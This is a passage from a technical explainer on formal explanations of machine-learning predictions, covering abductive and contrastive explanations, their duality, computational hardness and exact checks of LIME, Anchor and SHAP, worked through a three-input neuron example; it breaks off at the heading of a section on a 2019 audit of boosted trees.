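# When explanations of machine-learning predictions do not imply the prediction or change with small changes in the input

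## What it means for an explanation to imply a prediction

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it may label a loan application "approve" or "refuse", or identify an image of a handwritten digit as one of ten numerals. Developers now build most classifiers by machine learning, adjusting a model's parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone can follow a small decision tree, but a neural network may have millions of parameters, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why one application was refused. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore built methods to explain individual predictions. Some, such as LIME, score every part of the input for importance. Others, such as Anchor, select a few parts and present them as enough to determine the prediction.

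An explanation that names a few features of an input may or may not imply the prediction. Suppose a bank's classifier refuses an applicant, and the explanation is the applicant's low income and large loan. If these two facts imply the refusal, the classifier must also refuse every other applicant with the same income and loan, whatever their age or savings. If it approves even one of them, the refusal also depended on something else.

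### Sufficient sets and abductive explanations

Write f for the classifier and x for the input whose prediction needs explaining. The components of x are its features: pixels in an image, words in a review, a person's age in a table. The domain is the set of inputs over which the explanation has to hold; for the moment, take it to be every input the classifier accepts. A set S of features is sufficient for the prediction f(x) when

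> for every z in the domain that agrees with x on S, f(z) = f(x).

An input z agrees with x on S if it has exactly the same value as x on each feature in S. Its other features can take any values the domain allows. A counterexample is an input in the domain that agrees with x on S but that the model assigns to a different class than x. One counterexample is enough to show that S is not sufficient.

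The set of all features is always sufficient, because only x itself agrees with x on every feature, but listing the entire input explains very little. An abductive explanation must therefore also be minimal, meaning that removing any feature from S would make it insufficient. A set can be minimal in this sense without being the smallest sufficient set. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, call minimal sets "subset-minimal" and the smallest ones "cardinally-minimal". They note that most work on neural networks uses subset-minimal sets because the smallest ones are much harder to compute.

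Falling back on the whole input as the explanation works only when all inputs have the same size, as with tables and fixed-size images. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that for graphs and strings, where an explanation is a piece cut out of the input, one complete input can sit inside another that has a different label. For example, the review "great" is positive but the review "not great" is negative, so containing the substring "great" does not guarantee a positive label, even though that substring is the whole of the first review.

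Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) introduced the definition to machine learning in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, for classifiers that compute the probability of a class from the features. They called such an explanation a PI-explanation, after the prime implicants of logic, which are conjunctions of conditions that make a formula true but no longer do so if any condition is removed. Their running example is a classifier that decides university admission from four yes-or-no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam passed and good grades. A student with a yes on all four is admitted, and this decision has three PI-explanations, each sufficient for admission: work experience and good grades; work experience, first application and exam; and first application, exam and grades. The number can grow quickly with more features. For a classifier that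 predicted a congressman's party from 16 votes, Shih and colleagues found 30 PI-explanations for one congressman's record, the shortest containing nine votes.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at the same notion through abduction and extended it to any model that can be written as a set of constraints, including neural networks. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it. Here the observation is the prediction, the hypotheses are the input's feature values, and the constraints describing the model serve as background theory. An explanation is a minimal subset of the feature values that, together with the constraints, entails the prediction. As Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge, logicians had long used abduction to compute explanations, but applying it to learned models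 was new. Marques-Silva (2024), in the survey *Logic-Based Explainability*, traces the field to these two papers and treats the prime-implicant and abductive views as equivalent.

Terminology varies between papers. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) renamed PI-explanations "sufficient reasons" in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. Other researchers use "sufficient reason" for any sufficient set, minimal or not, and papers in the abductive tradition often call such a set a "weak" abductive explanation.

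### A neuron with three inputs

Suppose a single artificial neuron has three features a, b and c, each between 0 and 1. It predicts class 1 when the score 2a + b + c − 2 is above 0, and class 0 otherwise. For the input (0.9, 0.8, 0.3), the score is 1.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 − 2 = 0.9, so the neuron predicts class 1.

Fixing feature a at 0.9 is not sufficient over all inputs, even though a has the largest weight and the largest value. The counterexample is (0.9, 0, 0), where the score is −0.2. If a and b are both fixed, the score cannot fall below 0.6 for any value of c. If a and c are fixed, it cannot fall below 0.1 for any value of b. Fixing b and c is not sufficient, because the score falls to −0.9 when a = 0, so fixing only one of them is not sufficient either. The abductive explanations are therefore {a, b} and {a, c}.

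Adding up the possible drops in the score shows this more quickly. The prediction stays the same as long as the score drops by less than 0.9. Freeing a can lower the score by up to 1.8, freeing b by up to 0.8 and freeing c by up to 0.3, and these drops add up because each feature enters the sum separately. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when freeing all the features outside it can lower the score by less than 0.9 in total. Freeing the features with the smallest drops first, for as long as the total stays below 0.9, leaves a smallest explanation. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) gives a log-linear algorithm for linear classifiers like this one. Refaeli and colleagues apply a similar test to networks whose score is a sum of smaller functions, each reading some of the features. If two of these functions share a feature, a set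 that passes the test is still sufficient, but a set that fails may be sufficient too.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction when they are free to vary and the rest stay fixed. For the neuron, these sets are {a} and {b, c}, because lowering a alone can change the prediction to class 0, as can lowering b and c together, but lowering only b or only c cannot. An abductive explanation must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, since otherwise it would leave a complete contrastive set free to vary. The minimal sets that do this are again {a, b} and {a, c}. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, show that this correspondence also holds when the domain contains only inputs near x.

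### What the implication ranges over

Whether {a} implies the prediction depends on which inputs count. Four versions of sufficiency are in use, and they differ in what may happen to the features outside S:

- Whole-space: the prediction stays the same for every combination of values of the other features.
- Distance-restricted: it stays the same for every combination that keeps the input within a distance ε of x.
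- Probabilistic: it stays the same with at least a stated probability when the other features vary at random under a stated distribution.
- Fixed-baseline: it stays the same when the other features take one chosen set of replacement values, such as a mask symbol in place of each word.

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) define the distance-restricted, probabilistic and fixed-baseline versions, and call the distance-restricted one "robust". Huang and Marques-Silva had added distance to the definition of abductive explanations so that existing tools for finding adversarial examples (nearby inputs with a different prediction) could also compute explanations.

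For the neuron, the distance between two inputs is the largest change in any one feature. Within 0.3 of the input, b can fall to 0.5 and c to 0. If a is held at 0.9, the score stays at 0.3 or above, so {a} is sufficient. If no feature is held, a can also fall to 0.6, which takes the score to −0.3, so {a} is minimal. The set {b, c} is also an abductive explanation on this domain, with twice as many features. Holding both b and c keeps the score at 0.3 or above even when a falls to 0.6, but releasing either one lets the score reach exactly 0, which is class 0. Within 0.1 of the input, the score stays at 0.5 or above even if no feature is held.

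| Domain | Abductive explanations of class 1 |
|---|---|
| Every input in [0,1]³ | {a, b} and {a, c} |
| Inputs within 0.3 | {a} and {b, c} |
| Inputs within 0.1 | the empty set |

An empty explanation means that no input in the domain gets another class, so there is no feature to name. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, describe this as a case with no valid explanation, while Darwiche and Hirth accept the empty explanation. In Huang and Marques-Silva's published example, the explanation shrinks as it does in the table. Their classifier has three real-valued features, and the explanation needs all three over the whole space but only one within distance 1.

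An explanation can also be judged by its precision, which is the share of matching inputs that get the same prediction under a stated distribution. With a at 0.9, the class stays 1 as long as b + c is above 0.2. If b and c are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this happens 98% of the time, so {a} has a precision of 0.98 and would pass a 95% threshold despite the counterexample. Shih and colleagues describe the output of Anchor as a probabilistic extension of their own explanations in this sense. Another test replaces b and c with fixed baseline values, and the result depends on which values are used. Setting both to 0 flips the class, while setting both to 0.5 keeps it at 1, with a score of 0.8.

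A common objection to the whole-space version is that many of the inputs it covers could never occur. Marques-Silva describes one response, which is to infer constraints on the inputs and require sufficiency only where they hold. If b + c never fell below 0.3 in practice, (0.9, 0, 0) would be excluded and {a} would be sufficient, by a margin of 0.1. This response depends on how accurate the constraints are.

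### Finding an explanation by deletion

Ignatiev and colleagues give a simple procedure that returns an abductive explanation of any model they can encode, provided a solver can decide whether a set is sufficient:

1. Start with S as the set of all features.
2. Take a feature that has not had its turn and ask whether S without it still implies the prediction.
3. If so, drop the feature from S. If not, keep it.
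4. Go on until every feature has had its turn, and return S.

In step 2, the solver searches for a counterexample, which is an input that agrees with x on the remaining features but gets another class. If none exists, the feature is removed from the explanation. If the solver finds one, the feature has to stay, because, as *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) explains, the class can be changed by altering only features outside the explanation. For neural networks, the solver is usually a verifier, a program that proves a property of the network for every input in a region, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. An input with n features requires n such searches.

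Here are two runs on the neuron over all inputs. Each cell gives the lowest score that remains possible once the feature goes.

| Order | First test | Second test | Third test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | without a: −0.9, keep a | without b: 0.1, drop b | without c: −0.2, keep c | {a, c} |
| c, b, a | without c: 0.6, drop c | without b: −0.2, keep b | without a: −1.2, keep a | {a, b} |

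The procedure deletes whichever of b and c it tests first and must then keep the other. Both results are correct. Refaeli and colleagues warn that the outcome "can depend strongly on the deletion order". The order can affect the size of the explanation as well as its content. Within distance 0.3, a run that tests a first ends with {b, c}, and a run that tests b first ends with {a}.

A single pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so a feature that was indispensable while many others were fixed remains indispensable when fewer are. However, testing each feature separately against the full set and then dropping all those that pass can leave an insufficient set. In the neuron, b and c can each be dropped alone, but dropping both leaves {a}, which is insufficient. Boumazouza and colleagues make this point in general terms because it makes it harder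 to speed up the procedure by freeing many features at once.

### Three different failures

*The named features do not imply the prediction.* Suppose a method returns {a} for the neuron and presents it as sufficient over all inputs. The input (0.9, 0, 0) is a counterexample. An explanation offered as sufficient is optimistic if some matching input in the domain gets another prediction. Darwiche and Hirth use "optimistic" slightly more narrowly, for a strict subset of an abductive explanation, and call a strict superset "pessimistic". Their definition of "optimistic" includes {a} but excludes {b, c}, although {b, c} also has counterexamples. The pessimistic {a, b, c} includes an unnecessary feature but does imply the prediction.

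A strict abductive explanation always implies the prediction on its own domain, because its definition requires that no counterexample exist there. For the whole-space version, Darwiche and Hirth prove that two inputs sharing an abductive explanation get the same decision. If the decisions differed, the shared conditions would entail both the formula for "yes" and the formula for "no", which is impossible for conditions that some input satisfies. So a counterexample to a supposed abductive explanation either lies outside the domain or shows that the set never met the definition, perhaps because of a bug or because nobody checked. For example, the input (0.9, 0, 0) is not a counterexample to the claim that {a} suffices within distance 0.3, since its value of b is 0.8 away from the original.

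The guarantee covers only the class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* stresses that two inputs covered by the same explanation can get the same class with very different confidence. For example, under the explanation {a, c}, the neuron's score ranges from 0.1 to 1.1.

*The guarantee does not extend to small changes in the named features.* An abductive explanation fixes each named feature at its exact value in the input, as Marques-Silva notes. For example, {a, c} is an explanation over the whole space when a is 0.9, but not when a falls to 0.84. The neuron still puts (0.84, 0.8, 0.3) in class 1, with a score of 0.78, but a = 0.84 and c = 0.3 no longer imply that class, because (0.84, 0, 0.3) scores −0.02. In the other explanation, {a, b}, both features can fall together by any amount less than 0.2 without producing a counterexample, while the limit for {a, c} is about 0.033. An abductive explanation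 that still holds when its named features vary by up to δ is called δ-robust. The basic definition does not favour the more robust of two explanations.

Exact values can also make an explanation look narrower than necessary. In an example from Ignatiev and colleagues, a model puts a pair of integers in class 1 if at least one is positive. For the pair (3, 2), one abductive explanation is that the first integer equals 3, although any positive integer in that position would also guarantee class 1.

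Stability is the degree to which a method gives similar explanations for similar inputs with the same prediction. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), which deals with methods that score features, lists stability under small perturbations first among four axioms for reliable explanations. The deletion procedure can violate this axiom. If it tries to delete features in the order a, b, c, it returns {a, c} for (0.9, 0.8, 0.3) and {a, b} for (0.84, 0.8, 0.3). Each set is an abductive explanation of its own input, but reducing a by 0.06 replaced c with b.

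How far such a change in explanation counts against a method is debatable. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024), a typology of failures, argues that when a model's output changes steeply, a faithful explanation has to change with it, and that users may see this as a defect or as a desired property. The neuron's explanation changed partly because {a, c} is no longer sufficient once a is 0.84. But {a, b} was sufficient for both inputs, and the procedure would have returned it both times if it had considered the features in the order c, b, a.

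An explanation method can have either stability or sufficiency without the other. A method that names {a} for every input to the neuron is stable, but over the whole input space {a} is not sufficient for the prediction at (0.9, 0.8, 0.3). Deletion in a random order never returns an insufficient set, but it can return different sets for the same input.

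## What has been proved about sufficient explanations

The deletion procedure never returns an insufficient set because a solver checks every step. The solver can do this because sufficiency is a question of logic about the model. Researchers have also used this logical approach to prove general results about explanations, including limits on what any method can achieve.

### Sufficiency as a satisfiability question

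To check whether S is sufficient, researchers first write the model as a formula that links the features to the class. They then add two conditions: each feature in S has its value from x, and the class is not f(x). If some assignment of values makes the whole formula true, that assignment is a counterexample. If none does, the formula is unsatisfiable and S is sufficient. For the three-input neuron and the set {a}, the formula is

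> s = 2a + b + c − 2, with a, b and c between 0 and 1, a = 0.9, and s ≤ 0.

Setting b and c to 0 gives the counterexample (0.9, 0, 0). If b is also fixed at 0.8, the score becomes 0.6 + c. No allowed value of c brings that down to 0, so {a, b} is sufficient.

The formula for a neural network includes an equation like this for every neuron. In a ReLU network, a neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so the formula has to allow two cases per neuron. With k neurons there are up to 2^k combinations, and a proof of sufficiency has to rule out counterexamples in every one. Some other models have simpler formulas. Marques-Silva reports that yes-or-no variables are enough for decision lists and for random forests that decide by majority vote. For these models, researchers can use SAT solvers, which are highly optimised programs that decide whether a formula with only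 yes-or-no variables can be true.

Anyone can check a solver's counterexample by running the model on it, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" can be trusted only if the solver is correct and the formula describes the model accurately. When Marques-Silva wrote the 2024 survey, work on certifying computed explanations had begun but covered only monotonic classifiers.

### The duality between abductive and contrastive explanations

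Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, used the formula to connect the two kinds of explanation. The input's feature values, together with the statement that the class is different, form a contradiction. A minimal set of feature values that keeps the contradiction is an abductive explanation. A minimal set whose removal ends the contradiction is a contrastive explanation. Raymond Reiter had studied such sets in the 1980s in order to diagnose faulty systems, and the main theorem carries over:

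- The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation.
- The contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every abductive explanation.

The first statement holds because freeing a set of features can change the prediction exactly when the set contains every feature of some contrastive explanation. The second holds because the prediction can change exactly when the features still held fixed are insufficient, which means that the freed set contains at least one feature from every abductive explanation.

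For the neuron, the contrastive explanations {a} and {b, c} already yielded the abductive explanations {a, b} and {a, c}. The abductive explanations also yield the contrastive ones. The set {a} shares an element with both {a, b} and {a, c}, and a set without a must contain both b and c to do the same, which gives {a} and {b, c} again.

The theorem can reveal mistakes in explanations found by inspection, as an example from Ignatiev and colleagues shows. They use a small decision tree that predicts whether a user reads or skips a text. The user skips all long texts, and also skips short texts that continue an old thread and have an unknown author. For a short text in a new thread by a known author, the tree predicts "reads". Changing the length alone can reverse this prediction, as can changing the thread and the author together. The duality therefore gives two abductive explanations, {length,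 thread} and {length, author}. Ignatiev and colleagues find the first by inspecting the tree and call it the only one, but the tree also predicts "reads" for every short text by a known author.

Every optimistic explanation shares no features with at least one contrastive explanation, whose features show how to repair it. For example, {a} shares no features with {b, c}, the set of features changed in the counterexample (0.9, 0, 0). Adding either b or c to {a} makes the explanation sufficient.

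The duality also lets researchers list all the explanations of a prediction. For most kinds of model, according to Marques-Silva, they adapt an algorithm called MARCO, which was designed to analyse contradictory formulas. On the neuron, such a search might start by finding that holding b and c is insufficient, so {a} is contrastive and every abductive explanation must include a. Holding a alone is also insufficient, but adding either b or c makes it sufficient, so {b, c} is contrastive. The next candidate must contain at least one member of each contrastive set. {a, b} does, and it is sufficient. The only remaining candidate that does not contain {a, b} is {a, c}, which is also sufficient and completes the list.

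### Adversarial examples and the empty explanation

If distance is measured by the number of features that differ, contrastive explanations describe adversarial examples, which are nearby inputs that get a different class. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that changing some set of *k* features can change the prediction exactly when an input with another class differs from *x* in at most *k* features. The size of the smallest contrastive explanation is therefore the minimum number of features an attacker has to alter. For the neuron, that number is one, although *a* has to fall from 0.9 to 0.45.

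Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, had proved a more general version that does not start from a particular input. For a given class, list the minimal conditions that guarantee it and the minimal conditions that rule it out. Every condition on one list must contradict every condition on the other, since an input that met both would have two classes. The paper's example is a set of rules for whether a restaurant customer should wait for a table. Two conditions guarantee waiting:

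- the restaurant has some patrons and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes;
- it is the weekend, prices are not in the top band and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes.

Three conditions rule out waiting: an estimated wait over 60 minutes, a weekday without "some patrons", and top prices without "some patrons". Each contradicts both conditions for waiting.

The second list can be used to find the nearest adversarial example. For each condition on the list, the method changes only the input features that violate it, then selects the result closest to the original input. One of the paper's inputs is a weekday visit to an expensive French restaurant with some patrons and an estimated wait of up to 10 minutes, for which the rules predict waiting. Each of the three conditions needs only one change, either to the number of patrons or to the estimated wait. The method gives the exact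 minimum, but it needs the complete list of conditions, which can be very long for a large model.

A classifier is locally robust at x if every input within distance ε has the same class as x. The distance-restricted abductive explanation is empty exactly when this holds, because there is then no contrastive explanation for it to share a feature with. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) uses the duality between abductive and contrastive explanations within distance ε to adapt existing algorithms for listing explanations.

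Izza and Marques-Silva also raise the question of which values of ε change the set of explanations. For the neuron, the answer follows from the largest drop in the score that each distance allows:

| Largest allowed change per feature | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.225 | the empty set | none |
| From 0.225 to below 0.3 | {a}, {b} and {c} | {a, b, c} |
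| From 0.3 to below 0.45 | {a} and {b, c} | {a, b} and {a, c} |
| From 0.45 to below 0.6 | {a} | {a} |
| 0.6 and above | {a, b} and {a, c} | {a} and {b, c} |

Enlarging the domain can remove features from an explanation as well as add them. At distance ε = 0.25, fixing only c guarantees the class. At 0.5, no explanation includes c, and from 0.6 onwards c appears again, together with a. A distance-restricted explanation therefore means little without its ε.

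An empty explanation at one input is also no evidence that other inputs are locally robust. With real-valued features, any straight line between two inputs of different classes contains a point where the class changes. However small ε is, inputs close enough to that point are not locally robust. Marques-Silva concludes that robustness can be validated only on a chosen set of test inputs.

### How hard explanations are to compute

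The results on computing time sort problems into classes by difficulty. A problem is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, and every known algorithm for one can need exponentially many steps.

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) determine how hard it is to find a smallest sufficient set for a ReLU network. The yes-or-no version of the problem asks whether a sufficient set with at most k features exists. How hard this is depends on what checking a proposed set involves.

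With a fixed baseline, checking whether S is sufficient takes one run of the network, on an input that combines the features in S with the replacement values. Searching for a sufficient set is harder because n features give 2^n candidate sets, and this search problem is NP-complete.

Robust sufficiency requires the prediction to hold for every input within ε, so checking one set means searching for a counterexample. This check is in coNP, the class of problems where a "no" answer has a quickly verifiable proof (here, the counterexample) but a "yes" answer may not. Finding a smallest sufficient set adds a search over sets, and the combined problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Even a machine that could decide in one step whether any given set is sufficient would still need to do an NP-type search among the sets.

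A single counterexample does not disprove probabilistic sufficiency, which depends on the share of matching inputs that keep the predicted class. The complexity class PP covers counting questions of this type, such as whether more than half of all cases have some property. The problem becomes NP^PP-hard when it also involves searching for a small sufficient set.

Settling for a set that is only roughly the smallest does not help in the worst case:

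| Sufficiency | Checking one set | Finding a smallest set | Guaranteeing a set close to the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | one run of the network | NP-complete | NP-hard within a factor n^(1−ε) |
| Robust | search for a counterexample | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-hard within a factor n^(1/2−ε) |
| Probabilistic | estimate of a share | NP^PP-hard | NP-hard within a factor n^(1−ε) |

In the last column, ε is any positive number, however small, and is not a distance. The whole input is at most n times as large as a smallest explanation with at least one feature. A factor just below n is therefore hardly better than no guarantee, but even that is NP-hard to achieve for the fixed-baseline and probabilistic versions.

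Finding a minimal explanation takes much less computation than finding a smallest one. For robust sufficiency, deletion finds a minimal explanation with n sufficiency checks, each of them a robustness check, and doesn't search over sets. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), a paper on linear models that may decline to answer, attributes the difference to having to search all possible abductive explanations for the smallest. The difference appears in simple models too. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, summarise earlier proofs that finding a minimal explanation of a decision tree takes polynomial time, while finding a smallest one is NP-hard.

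The difficulty of finding a sufficient explanation can depend as much on details of the model as on its size. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that give an input the majority label of its k closest stored examples. With ordinary Euclidean distance and a fixed k, a minimal explanation can be found in polynomial time. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute differences in each feature, this still holds for k = 1, but for k = 3 or more, even checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete. Finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard under both distances.

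Deletion is also not guaranteed to find a minimal explanation when sufficiency is probabilistic, because holding another feature can lower the precision. Suppose the neuron's features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Half of all inputs get class 1 when no feature is held, but only 40% do when c is held at 0.3, which is below its average. At a precision threshold of 45%, the empty set is therefore sufficient and {c} is not. So even if removing any single feature from a set makes it insufficient, a smaller subset may still be sufficient. According to Bassan, Huang and Katz, finding even a minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard for decision trees.

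They also prove that the problem becomes easier when one set of features is used for all inputs and judged by its average performance. Holding c at its own value in each input raises the average share of unchanged predictions from 50% to about 54%, because the gains where c is informative outweigh the losses elsewhere. Holding more features never lowers this average, so deletion works again. When the distribution is a finite dataset, deletion takes polynomial time for any model that can be run. But a set chosen for its average performance may explain a particular prediction poorly.

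These are all worst-case results. Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that they do not directly bound the running time of heuristic methods, and Marques-Silva points out that modern solvers often solve problems that take exponential time in theory. Barceló and colleagues found that, for k = 1, solvers explained predictions on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points in under two minutes, even for the NP-hard versions. Neural networks have been harder, and most of the progress on them has come from verifiers.

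### When features depend on one another

Limiting the domain to inputs that satisfy known constraints removes counterexamples that cannot occur. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2023) prove that every abductive explanation over the whole input space contains an explanation under the constraints, so existing explanations stay the same or get smaller. They also show that the constraints allow new explanations that have little to do with the model.

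Suppose a classifier has two yes-or-no features and outputs 1 exactly when the first is 0, regardless of the second. Suppose also that whenever the first feature is 1, the second is 1 as well. Then "the second feature is 0" is an abductive explanation for the input (0, 0), because every possible input with a 0 in the second position also has a 0 in the first, and so gets the same prediction. Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous.

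An input can have very many abductive explanations. In another of their examples, the classifier uses only the last of n features, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the others are 1. For the input with all features equal to 1, every set of ⌊n/2⌋ other features is an abductive explanation. With 20 features, there are 92,378 such sets, and none includes the only feature the classifier uses.

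Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs that match them. They discard an explanation if another sufficient one covers all the same inputs and more. Suppose a classifier gives class 1 to anyone who is a woman or pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, both "woman" and "pregnant" are sufficient, but "woman" also covers women who are not pregnant, so only "woman" remains. In the example with 20 features, only the explanation that names the last feature remains.

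Taking coverage into account makes the computation harder. Checking that a set is sufficient is coNP-complete, while checking that no other explanation has strictly larger coverage is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Like Σ₂ᵖ, the class Π₂ᵖ involves two layers of search.

### When only a sample of inputs is available

Nobody can write a formula for a model that is available only through its predictions. One response is to require an explanation to be sufficient only over a sample of inputs, such as the training data. This takes little computation for any model. With m inputs in the sample and n features, checking whether a set of features is sufficient takes on the order of mn steps, and finding a minimal sufficient set takes on the order of mn². Cooper and Amgoud place LIME and Anchor among the methods that build explanations from a subset of inputs.

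The drawback of this approach is that an explanation can hold throughout the sample and fail outside it. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier outputs 1 when its first two features are both 1 or its last two are both 1. In a sample of six inputs, the second feature is 1 whenever the first is. The first feature alone is therefore a minimal explanation on the sample for the input (1, 1, 1, 1), but it fails over the whole input space because the classifier outputs 0 for (1, 0, 0, 0).

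Explanations of different predictions can also contradict each other. Suppose a model classifies a mouse as a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle as not a mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two explanations together imply that it is and is not a mammal. Whole-space explanations cannot conflict in this way, because the model assigns each input only one class.

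Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, set out ten properties that such a method might have and work out which combinations are possible. Their central result is that no method can satisfy these four together:

- Feasibility: an explanation uses only feature values of the input it explains.
- Success: every input gets at least one explanation.
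- Irreducibility: no part of an explanation can go without a counterexample appearing in the sample.
- Coherence: explanations of inputs with different classes never fit the same input.

A sample of four inputs with three yes-or-no features is enough to produce the conflict. Suppose 000 and 101 are in class 0, and 100 and 111 are in class 1. For 000, the only minimal explanation is that the first feature is 0, because 100 agrees with 000 on the other two features. For 111, the only minimal explanation is that the second feature is 1, because 101 agrees with 111 on the other two. The input 010 matches both explanations, which imply different classes. To avoid this, a method has to leave 000 or 111 unexplained, or give one of them a longer explanation than the sample requires.

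Irreducibility also conflicts with consistency as the sample grows. An irreducible method that satisfies feasibility, success and sufficiency on the sample cannot guarantee either that its explanations will remain valid when new inputs are added or that new inputs will only remove explanations. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, and the sample contains only 00 and 01. The minimal explanation of 00 is that the second feature is 0. Once 10 is added to the sample, the explanation needs both features, although the model and the input being explained have not changed.

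Amgoud and colleagues describe coherent methods that give up irreducibility, and test them on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features. Minimal explanations on this sample are very short. For example, the antelope is a mammal because it gives milk, and the crow is a bird because it has feathers. No animal in the data has both milk and feathers, but the explanations don't rule out such an animal. One coherent method keeps only explanations that conflict with no other sufficient set in the sample. For the antelope, it returned an explanation with 14 of the 16 features, none of which could be removed.

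Their other main proposal fits a decision tree that agrees with the model on the whole sample, and then explains the tree over the whole space. The tree for the zoo data separates mammals from all other animals by milk alone, so milk is again a sufficient explanation for the antelope, and any explanation for the crow must include the absence of milk. This keeps explanations short and free of contradictions. However, many trees agree with the model on the sample and differ elsewhere, and Amgoud and colleagues concede that choosing among them is essentially arbitrary. The explanation is proved for the tree, but for the original model it is guaranteed only on the sample.

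None of these theorems establishes how often LIME, Anchor or SHAP highlights features that do not imply the prediction. The hardness proofs use networks that encode logical formulas, not networks trained on data, and the four-input sample proves only that a conflict can occur. The rate depends on the trained model and its data, so researchers have had to measure it by checking exactly whether the highlighted features imply the prediction.

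## Exact checks of LIME, Anchor and SHAP

LIME, SHAP and Anchor treat the model as a black box. They run it on many altered copies of an input and build the explanation from the resulting predictions, so they work with any model. An exact check requires the model as a formula that a solver can use, so most checks have used tabular data and models small enough to encode.

### How the three methods work

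LIME (2016) makes random changes to the input, records the model's prediction for each altered copy, and fits a linear formula to these predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the features' scores, and the user can limit how many features receive one. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME does not require the formula to match the model's output, even at the original input.

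SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the members of a team. Let v(S) be the model's average output over the inputs that agree with x on the set S. With n features, the score of feature i is the sum, over all sets S that do not contain i, of

> |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

This is the average change in output from fixing feature i, over every order in which the features could be fixed. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so SHAP approximates the sum. For the three-input neuron, with features independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the exact scores at (0.9, 0.8, 0.3) are 0.47 for a, 0.08 for b and −0.05 for c. They add up to 0.5, the difference between the prediction (1) and the average output (0.5). Feature c gets a negative score because its value, 0.3, is low, yet {a,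 c} is one of the two minimal sets that guarantee class 1.

When features depend on each other, the result also depends on how SHAP averages. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), the most widely used SHAP software averages over the other features ignoring the values of the fixed ones, because this is much simpler to estimate. It can therefore run the model on combinations of feature values that never occur.

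LIME's creators, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the scores with a rule. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", which their model rated positive, the rule is that the words "not" and "bad" are both present. They call such a rule an anchor if its precision is at least a threshold τ. Since Anchor can only estimate precision from samples, the formal promise has two layers of probability:

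> P(precision(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95, which allows for some inputs that match the rule but get a different prediction, and δ to 0.05, which allows for unlucky samples.

Anchor starts its search from an empty rule, which matches every input. In each round it extends its current candidates by one condition, samples inputs that match each new candidate, and keeps the ten that seem most precise. Among the rules that pass the threshold, it returns the one with the largest coverage, which is the share of samples the rule applies to. For tabular data, Anchor fixes the features in the rule and copies all the others from one real row. The copied values therefore occur together in the data, but they may not fit the fixed ones.

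### Turning scores into sets

A solver can check an anchor directly, because it names a set of features. LIME and SHAP return scores, and neither method claims that its top features are sufficient. To test them, researchers have to choose a rule for turning scores into a set, and they have used at least three:

- Take as many of the top features as a proven explanation of the same prediction contains.
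- Take every feature whose score has the sign that supports the prediction.
- Take a fixed number of top features, such as five.

The choice can affect the result. For the neuron, taking only the top feature gives {a}, which is insufficient, while the sign rule gives {a, b}, which is sufficient.

*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a more extreme example. The classifier has four features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when the fourth is 1 and exactly two of the first three are 1. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1) it outputs 0, and the only abductive explanation consists of the first three features. Their exact Shapley values are −0.12 each, while the fourth feature, which appears in no abductive explanation, gets 0.17. The three features with the largest absolute values therefore include the fourth and leave out one that the explanation needs. The sign rule happens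 to pick the right three. Marques-Silva concludes that Shapley values can mislead people about the relative importance of features. Better approximation would not help, because these values are exact.

### The 2019 audit of boosted trees

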